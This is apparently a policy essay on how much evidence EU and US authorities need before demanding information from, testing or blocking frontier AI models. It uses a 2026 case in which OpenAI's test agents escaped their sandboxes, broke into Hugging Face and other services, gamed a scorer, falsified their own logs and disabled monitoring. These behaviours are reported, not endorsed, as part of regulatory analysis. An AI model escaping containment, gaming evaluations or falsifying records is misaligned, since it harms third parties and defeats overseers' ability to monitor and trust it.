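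The panel can seek evidence before it votes on an alert. At its "duly substantiated" request, the European Commission may demand information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work and the demand is proportionate. The panel can then base an alert on that information.

The AI Office can test systemic-risk models without an alert, so the panel's vote matters mainly as evidence. A provider would struggle to argue in court that a test had no basis if 31 independent experts had given written reasons for it.

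### Requiring changes and blocking a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to meet its duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". To require measures against a systemic risk, the Commission also needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The article sets no specific evidentiary requirement for withdrawal, the harshest of these measures. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than is needed to order a fix. EU courts would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law generally requires an authority to choose the mildest measure that works. In practice, the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a fix.

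A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Christoph points out that EU antitrust cases often end the same way, with no finding that anyone broke the law.

The Commission can issue an interim order before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the matter is urgent and there is an apparent infringement. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the systemic risks their models pose, a duty nearly as broad as the ban on concerted practices at issue in the Michelin case. The Commission could probably find an apparent infringement easily if Fennimore sold its water-plant model in the EU with weak safeguards, but it probably could not find one if Fennimore tightly restricted access to the model and documented how it did so.

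The interim order may be open to challenge. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim orders, whereas the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has a separate article for them. The Commission created this power in an implementing regulation, which is supposed only to fill in the details of a law, so the first provider to receive an order could readily argue that the Commission exceeded its authority.

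Under the 2026 regulation, a provider can also see the Commission's file only after being notified of preliminary findings, and even then only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted documents. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but a request for documents or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

### Reports and investigations in three US states

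California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers that deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers have these duties even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois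 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits may give Illinois officials evidence that reports alone would not, because an auditor can find problems that the developer missed or chose not to report.

A law can require developers to report incidents without giving officials the power to investigate. Under California's SB 53, developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can also send reports. But the law does not let the office demand documents or test a model when a report looks incomplete. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but has to prove the violation in court.

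California's attorney general can investigate before suing by using a general subpoena power that is much older than SB 53. The California Supreme Court adopted the reasoning of *Morton Salt* in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), so the attorney general can subpoena records just to check that a developer is obeying the law.

New York requires slightly more. An agency that issues a subpoena there must have authority, a relevant subject and some factual basis for the inquiry. The state's highest court applied this rule in *Myerson v. Lentini Bros.* (1973). A signed email from a former engineer would very likely provide that basis, and an anonymous one might if it named a tool and a month. In Illinois, the consumer fraud law lets the attorney general demand records if they believe an investigation is in the public interest. That power would suit a case where a developer misled its customers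 about safety, but it is less obviously useful for a missing audit.

Under SB 53, a large developer has some influence over what the state can suspect it of, because it violates the law if it does not follow its own safety framework. If a company promises to test whether every model could help attack water systems, skipping a test breaks the law, but it may not if the company promised only "appropriate" testing. The statute limits this problem by listing topics that every framework must cover, but a vague framework still gives an attorney general less to investigate.

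### Voluntary tests and an involuntary shutdown

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier developers. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It requires federal agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

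Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, and they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

A capability threshold is partly a scope threshold, because it determines which models the scheme covers, and partly an evidentiary one, because it relies on evidence of what a model can do. That evidence makes it a better guide to danger than training compute. But the NSA can't know whether a model is above the threshold until somebody has tested it, so the scheme depends on the developer's cooperation from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria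 are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The government has not published the threshold either. De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret, and argues that officials could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. For decades, the government published the key lengths that brought encryption products under export control but kept its methods of assessment secret. A published list of dangerous abilities could tell attackers what to look for, but an entry such as "can find and exploit flaws in software without help" would tell them very little that they don't already know.

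De Mooy also wants developers to be able to release a model by default if its review runs out of time. US drug law had the same default until the thalidomide disaster. Such a default protects companies from officials who never decide, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves products it has not finished reviewing.

While the order asked for volunteers, the government also used compulsion. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, and the Congressional Research Service refers to the administration requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. No published rule stated what evidence the government needed to do this, and Anthropic's customers lost the service without warning. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such orders, exempts most decisions made under it from the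 law that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court.

The federal threshold is higher for testing a model than for blocking one, which is backwards. The government needs a developer's consent to run a test, which burdens the developer little, but it has blocked a model without a public standard for doing so. A government that cannot require a test may resort to a shutdown sooner than it otherwise would.

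The government used to have a compulsory step of the milder kind. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and a president could rescind the 2026 order as easily.

### What the bills would require

Several bills would give federal powers a firmer basis. They differ mostly in who would have to prove what before the government could block a model.

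The FRONTIER Act dates from July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's first version consisted largely of standing duties that grew with the developer's size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since put forward a stronger version.

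*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares Trahan's revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator that wanted to block a model would probably have to make the case that the model was dangerous. The EPA is in a similar position when it tries to restrict an existing chemical.

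The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. As with new drugs, the developer would have to apply to the regulator, which could refuse without first finding evidence against the developer. The strictness of this requirement would depend on what the developer had to show and what happened if the regulator took too long to decide. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator also argued for requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

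The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would need no trigger to ask questions, much as the SEC needs none to examine a broker's books. But evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for years may come to see things the company's way. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The AI Office has shown interest in a similar approach, inviting experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

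Anthropic's proposal sets the highest threshold. Under the confidential draft, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. That is plausible, since the summer's export control order did not require a judge's approval.

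Under Anthropic's approach, a judge would have protected the company and its customers from a sudden shutdown on secret grounds. But the approach requires the danger to be "imminent". If a model's weights have leaked, or a rogue copy is already running, the danger may become imminent only when a court order can no longer do much about it. A judge could instead review a temporary order within days of the government issuing it, which would provide most of the protection without delaying the government's action.

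The table sets these rules beside the older ones. The last four rows are proposals.

| Law or bill | Step | What the government needs | Closest older threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Information demand | A need to check compliance | *Morton Salt*, but a little stricter |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Testing for compliance | Insufficient answers | Chemical test orders since 2016 |
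| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Testing for systemic risk | A model in the systemic-risk group, and reasons | "May present", without a stated minimum |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Required safeguards | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | More than a drug safety signal |
| EU regulation 2026/1755 | Interim order | Urgent risk and an apparent infringement | Emergency suspension of a drug, plus a violation |
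| California attorney general | Subpoena | Relevance | *Morton Salt* |
| New York attorney general | Subpoena | Relevance and some factual basis | Between *Morton Salt* and reasonable suspicion |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Testing | The developer's consent | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Blocking | A dangerous model | Restricting an existing chemical |
| MONITOR Act | Blocking | Nothing, until it approves the model | Drug approval |
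| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside the company | Nothing | SEC examinations of brokers |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking | Proof to a court of imminent catastrophic risk | Stricter than suspending a drug |

None of the proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Their chances may then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the win partly to voters' worries about AI and data centers.

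Officials could respond differently to Fennimore's water-plant model under each of these laws. If Fennimore sold it in the EU, the AI Office could test it for systemic risk at once and then require safeguards, even if the company had followed every rule. California's attorney general could subpoena the two hundred pages of results to check that Fennimore had kept to its framework, but if it had, the attorney general could do nothing further under SB 53. Federal officials could test the model if Fennimore agreed, or perhaps use export controls to shut it down. The MONITOR Act would require Fennimore to get approval before releasing the model, but a company that planned to use it only internally might never need to apply.

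## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of each threshold

OpenAI has published dates for much of what its agents did before and during the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and for some of what its staff noticed. Those dates make it possible to work out when each threshold would have let an authority demand information, and whether that would have been before the break-in.

### What happened and who knew

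In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to contact one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

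| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on a shared server, asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An internal team, by late May |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders find agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
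| July 4–5 | Agents overload the shared server, and the security team opens an incident | The security team, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents set up a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| July 9 | An agent breaks into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
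| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role | Everyone |

By July 5, people on different teams at OpenAI had seen most of the warning signs but, as the company admits, did not escalate them well. Rebuilding the server also erased the agents' first message board, so some evidence was lost before any authority knew of a reason to inquire.

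OpenAI already had software that checked many models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on this evaluation. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, so a regulator should probably discount it a little.

After the disclosure, outsiders depended on what OpenAI chose to publish. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that the company had promised more detail without giving a date. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. By September 30, it had notified 100 outside organizations of its models' misbehavior, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Hugging Face had reported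 the attack to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told any federal agency.

### What the outside investigators could check

The best outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

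The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, they had succeeded in some places, though only on a small scale. An authority that demands a developer's logs therefore can't assume that the logs are accurate.

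The investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and concentrated on the last week. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, or how OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also redact unpublished information, although the investigators reported that they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew.

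METR has since argued for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

### The official responses

On June 12, before the breach, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states in a separate inquiry (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The responses below came after the breach.

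- **July 31:** The European Commission confirmed that it was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which had disclosed the day before that its models had entered three companies' systems during tests. The talks were informal. An official left open whether to "follow up more formally", according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- **Early August:** Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter did not demand answers, but Forkast reports that it warned of sanctions if OpenAI failed to keep the documents.
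- **August 24:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, to check compliance with the EU AI Act. Mätzler gives the date.
- **August 24:** Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) identifies the legal basis as an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The stated reason was a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026)).
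- **September and October:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September to determine whether OpenAI had failed in a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks by its models, including during testing. He announced a subpoena on October 1, a date that Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* confirms.
- **September 30 and October 14:** The FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, then sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The basis was consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
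- **By October 14:** The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays this from Euronews.
- **November 2:** Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.
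- **November 16:** California sued OpenAI for deceiving the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

Reports seem to differ on who received the AI Office's requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office sent general letters on August 24, and that a spokesman said two days later that more than 30 companies had received them. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission skipped some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Both reports can be right if there are more providers than the 30-odd that got letters. The Commission had been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic since July, so it may have skipped them in August and written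 to them later about the incidents. It may instead have included those questions in the August letters.

*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation began in the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it began before the OpenAI model went rogue, so the FTC probably opened it in June or early July. The breach therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, although the FTC later asked about safety incidents.

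Some officials announced conclusions along with their questions. Before Alabama had received any documents, it declared in its release that OpenAI had no oversight. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, described the model as released, although it was an internal prototype. Such statements don't make a subpoena unlawful, but they would help OpenAI argue that an authority had already made up its mind.

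California filed its suit 46 days after announcing its subpoena. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Bonta also argues that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". That claim depends heavily on the warning signs from May and June, so the state may need internal records that METR and Redwood did not examine.

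By early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law over these incidents.

### Whether the EU law covers a test that escapes

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to these incidents, which happened during testing. He considers it a stretch to call an escaped agent a model that its developer has put into service.

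An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The wording favors Scannell on the internal research model. The exemption depends on whether the model is on the market yet, not on where the damage occurs. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but defines this as a trial to gather data about a system's intended use, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test the model on Hugging Face.

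The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI distinguished Sol from a "pre-release" model, which suggests that customers could already use it. If so, OpenAI already had duties for Sol, including addressing the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Further testing of a model already on the market should not suspend those duties.

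Tech Policy Press notes that the duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the breach.

Even on the Commission's reading, the Act covers an internal test only after the model has escaped and affected someone in the EU. Article 91 requires no evidence of wrongdoing, but on this reading an inquiry into an internal test would in effect require an incident first. The dispute would matter even more if the AI Office wanted to test the research model itself, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted.

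### When the evidence met each threshold

The table assumes an authority that can demand documents from OpenAI. It lists the day OpenAI's staff had enough evidence separately from the day regulators did.

| Threshold | OpenAI's staff had enough evidence | Regulators had enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official curiosity | None needed | None needed |
| "May present" a risk | Late May | Arguably May 19 for AI agents in general; July 21 for OpenAI's |
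| Safety signal | June 27, arguably late May | July 16 for an unidentified agent; July 21 for OpenAI's |
| Reasonable suspicion of a violation | July 20 | July 21 |
| Proof of harm | July 20 | July 21 for the break-in; its full extent is still unclear |

The May 19 date comes from METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found, by one summary, that agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. That is a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting that such agents may present a risk, but not for singling out OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff had a basis for singling out the company in late May, when they saw an agent on the internet without permission.

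A drug safety signal can rest on very few cases. The June 27 alert would qualify by that standard, since it was at least the second time that staff had seen agents get around their restrictions. Regulators had a weaker signal on July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. There are few frontier developers, so an authority could have asked each of them that day whether its agents had been active on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know yet, but being asked might have led it to check. Its agents kept working their way into its own systems until July 19, so checking a few days earlier could have mattered.

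Reasonable suspicion came later because it requires a possible violation. An agent's escape from its test environment to the open internet does not obviously mean that its developer broke the law. The July 9 break-in at Modal's customer could have raised suspicion, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed it. Even after July 21, suspecting OpenAI of hacking is difficult, because computer crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law anyway, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. It was easier to suspect OpenAI of misleading customers about its safety, which may explain why Alabama, the FTC and California all turned to consumer protection.

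OpenAI's disclosure established that a break-in had happened, but the harm may have been modest. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the event as an incident and reported that no customer data was stolen, though OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had obtained limited private data. A threshold requiring proof of serious harm might therefore still not be met.

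The evidence on Vioxx passed the thresholds over about five years, so the choice of threshold mattered a great deal. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence about OpenAI's agents met four of the thresholds on the same day, ten days after the attack began, because regulators got nearly all of it from one announcement. Only a demand that required no evidence against OpenAI in particular could have come earlier.

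An earlier demand might not have prevented the breach. If an authority had asked OpenAI on June 1 for every case of unauthorized internet access by an agent, with 30 days to reply, the answer would have been due ten days before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what their colleagues had seen, so the lawyers drafting the reply might not have found out either. Officials who did learn about it might have treated it as unimportant, as the on-call staff did. The FTC already had an investigation open at the time of the break-in, or was about to open one, but it sent no demands until October.

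A duty to report near misses would have depended less on a regulator asking the right question at the right time. If OpenAI had been required to report the May 26 episode within 15 days, a regulator would have known by about June 10, a month before the break-in. California's SB 53 probably did not require that report, since nothing suggests the agent had tried to deceive OpenAI.

Once OpenAI disclosed the breach, the thresholds did not delay anyone. Any US attorney general with ordinary subpoena power could probably have used it on July 21. Alabama took 34 days, California 72 and the FTC 85. They may have needed that time to decide what to ask, or been waiting for OpenAI's own report. The preservation letter was the quickest formal step and the least burdensome for the company.

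### Changing the facts

If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27 and written an internal report on how its agents kept escaping, nobody outside the company would have been harmed. An authority that needed a suspected violation would probably have had none. The "may present" test would fit this case best, if the authority heard about the report.

When officials have no other violation to point to, they can turn to consumer protection law if the company has made public promises. California's suit cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The engineer's email made a similar claim about Fennimore AI. Such failures may break no rule by themselves, but they can make a public assurance of safety misleading. As with SB 53's safety frameworks, though, officials have less to suspect a developer of if it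 promises little.

Suppose instead that someone on the team that saw the late-May episode had phoned a state attorney general in June, without any documents. The caller's job and the specific date would be enough for a subpoena in California and probably in New York. The call might not support a raid under the *Michelin* test, since the Commission needs a record that others can check and a suspected infringement.

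A low threshold for demanding documents would also protect the caller, who would not need to copy confidential files to be taken seriously. OpenAI fired three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball describes. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which may be true even if their concerns were justified. The AI Incident Database also lists an article whose headline claims that OpenAI ignored employees who warned about its security.

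A complaint from a rival is weaker, because a rival benefits from an inquiry whether or not there is a problem. If rivals complain about 20% of developers with a serious problem and 10% of the others, a complaint raises the probability of a problem from 1% to about 2%. On the figures used for Fennimore, demanding documents is worthwhile once that probability reaches about 1.7%, so the complaint would barely justify a demand. It would be much stronger evidence if the rival were reporting what it had seen on its own systems. Hugging Face's records showed that an attack had happened, but not whose agents were responsible.

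Capelouto and Gold report that the FTC's investigation includes METR, an evaluator and the most unusual target of these inquiries. The FTC may demand information from anyone likely to have relevant material, so METR's inclusion does not necessarily mean that officials suspect it of anything. The October demands that the FTC confirmed went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Officials may be tempted to seek evidence from an evaluator, since it may hold confidential material from several developers and have fewer lawyers than any of them. But OpenAI let the METR and Redwood investigators see its transcripts voluntarily, and developers may share less if they expect the FTC to collect the results. Evaluators should not be fully exempt, though, because a developer's critics and its regulators may both need to know whether an evaluator softened its findings. A reasonable rule would be to ask the developer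 first and go to the evaluator only if the developer's answer is missing or doubtful, or if the question is about the evaluator's own conduct. There is no public sign that officials have targeted METR because they disliked what it published, but if they did, METR could make the same argument that Media Matters made against the FTC.

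## The case for a low threshold for information, and the case against it

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a government could have demanded information from the company only under a power that required no evidence against OpenAI. Some people think governments should have that power over every frontier developer, while others expect it to cause more trouble than it prevents. There are five main views on how much evidence an authority should need.

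### Five answers

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who would wait for demonstrated harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to rely on existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers and let the state seek damages when carelessness led to a catastrophe. The best reason for waiting is that lawmakers who guess at a danger may write rules for the wrong one, and those rules can stay in force after the mistake is discovered.

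But a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, as Casper and colleagues point out. Nine safe flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

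Most of these people objected to new duties and liability, not to government questions. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires routine reports to the state. The later California report by Bommasani and colleagues shares several authors with the 2024 article and recommends policies that generate evidence. Hardly anyone seems to believe that a government must see harm before it may ask questions.

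Others would require reasonable suspicion of a violation, as British antitrust law does even for a compulsory request for documents. The best argument for this is that without a threshold a judge has little to check. Civil liberties groups have made this argument about national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from phone companies, banks and internet providers without a judge's approval. Until 2001 the FBI generally needed "specific and articulable facts" linking the customer to a foreign power, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Terry v. Ohio*. The Patriot Act replaced this with relevance to an investigation. The FBI's requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, who also found that agents had repeatedly broken the rules. The September 11 attacks surely explain part of the increase,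 but it still suggests that demands can multiply quickly when investigators don't need specific facts to make them.

US chemical law treats a plausible risk, or the exposure of many people, as grounds for demanding information, even when no violation is suspected. Some people would apply the same threshold to AI. Bommasani and colleagues support relying on evidence of plausible risk, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. This threshold would let an authority ask about Fennimore AI's water-plant model, which breaks no rule. The threshold's weakness is that somebody outside the company has to know about the danger first.

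Casper and colleagues would require developers to provide information even without suspicion of wrongdoing. They distinguish rules about what a developer may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how it works, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. They argue that poor evidence can be a fair reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Applied to an inquiry, this view implies that an authority may ask questions without suspicion but needs more evidence for each more intrusive step.

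The most demanding approach is to make the developer prove safety first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that companies should notify the government before a very large training run. Over time, they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and wait for approval. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until independent tests show it is safe enough. This approach covers the period before release, which is when OpenAI's research model joined the attack on Hugging Face.

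Developers may be unable to prove before release that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behavior. A strict regulator might therefore have to refuse every model, while a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence. Either regulator would need information from the company to judge the evidence, so someone who wants proof before release can also want regulators to be able to question developers earlier, without first suspecting wrongdoing.

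### The argument for asking without suspicion

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises largely because researchers do not understand the models well enough and developers do not disclose information such as safety problems during development and internal test results. The UN's scientific panel on AI described much the same problem in July 2026, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

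A demand for information helps with the dilemma because, unlike a ban, it produces some of the missing evidence. The argument for making such demands without suspicion has five premises:

1. Some severe AI risks leave no evidence outside the company before a model is deployed.
2. The developer has most of the early evidence.
3. An authority that must have such evidence before it may ask will therefore often get it too late.
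4. An information demand costs little compared with the loss it may help to avert.
5. Safeguards can keep officials from abusing the power.

If all of this is true, an authority should need little or no suspicion to demand information. The same argument would not justify testing a model or searching an office without evidence, because those steps are more burdensome and do more damage when officials misuse them.

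### Disclosure without compulsion

A critic can reply that much of the evidence comes out anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports on their incidents and let outside evaluators see internal material, and their employees can talk to regulators.

But companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Even a company that wants to be open may not know everything. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that the public record of incidents is an undercount. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Hugging Face's first automated scan found a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by copying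 the attacker's decoding method.

The undercount also limits compelled disclosure, because a company cannot hand over records of anything its monitors missed. The company can still disclose how much it monitors, and a figure such as 20% would give an authority information that incident reports do not contain.

Companies may also withhold information because their rivals do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers who report voluntarily could each pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter to a frontier developer, and a company could still decline to join. Requiring every developer to provide the information solves this problem more simply.

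Whistleblowers can help only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and is willing to risk their career. When an agent left the first known note on OpenAI's shared server in May, apparently no person noticed, so nobody could have reported it. The law does not always protect people who come forward. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 protected some employees but New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections.

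### Evidence that the developer does not have

Officials can use an information demand to learn what a developer knows, but the developer may be wrong because nobody has produced the relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests. An authority that had asked for those scores before release would have found them reassuring.

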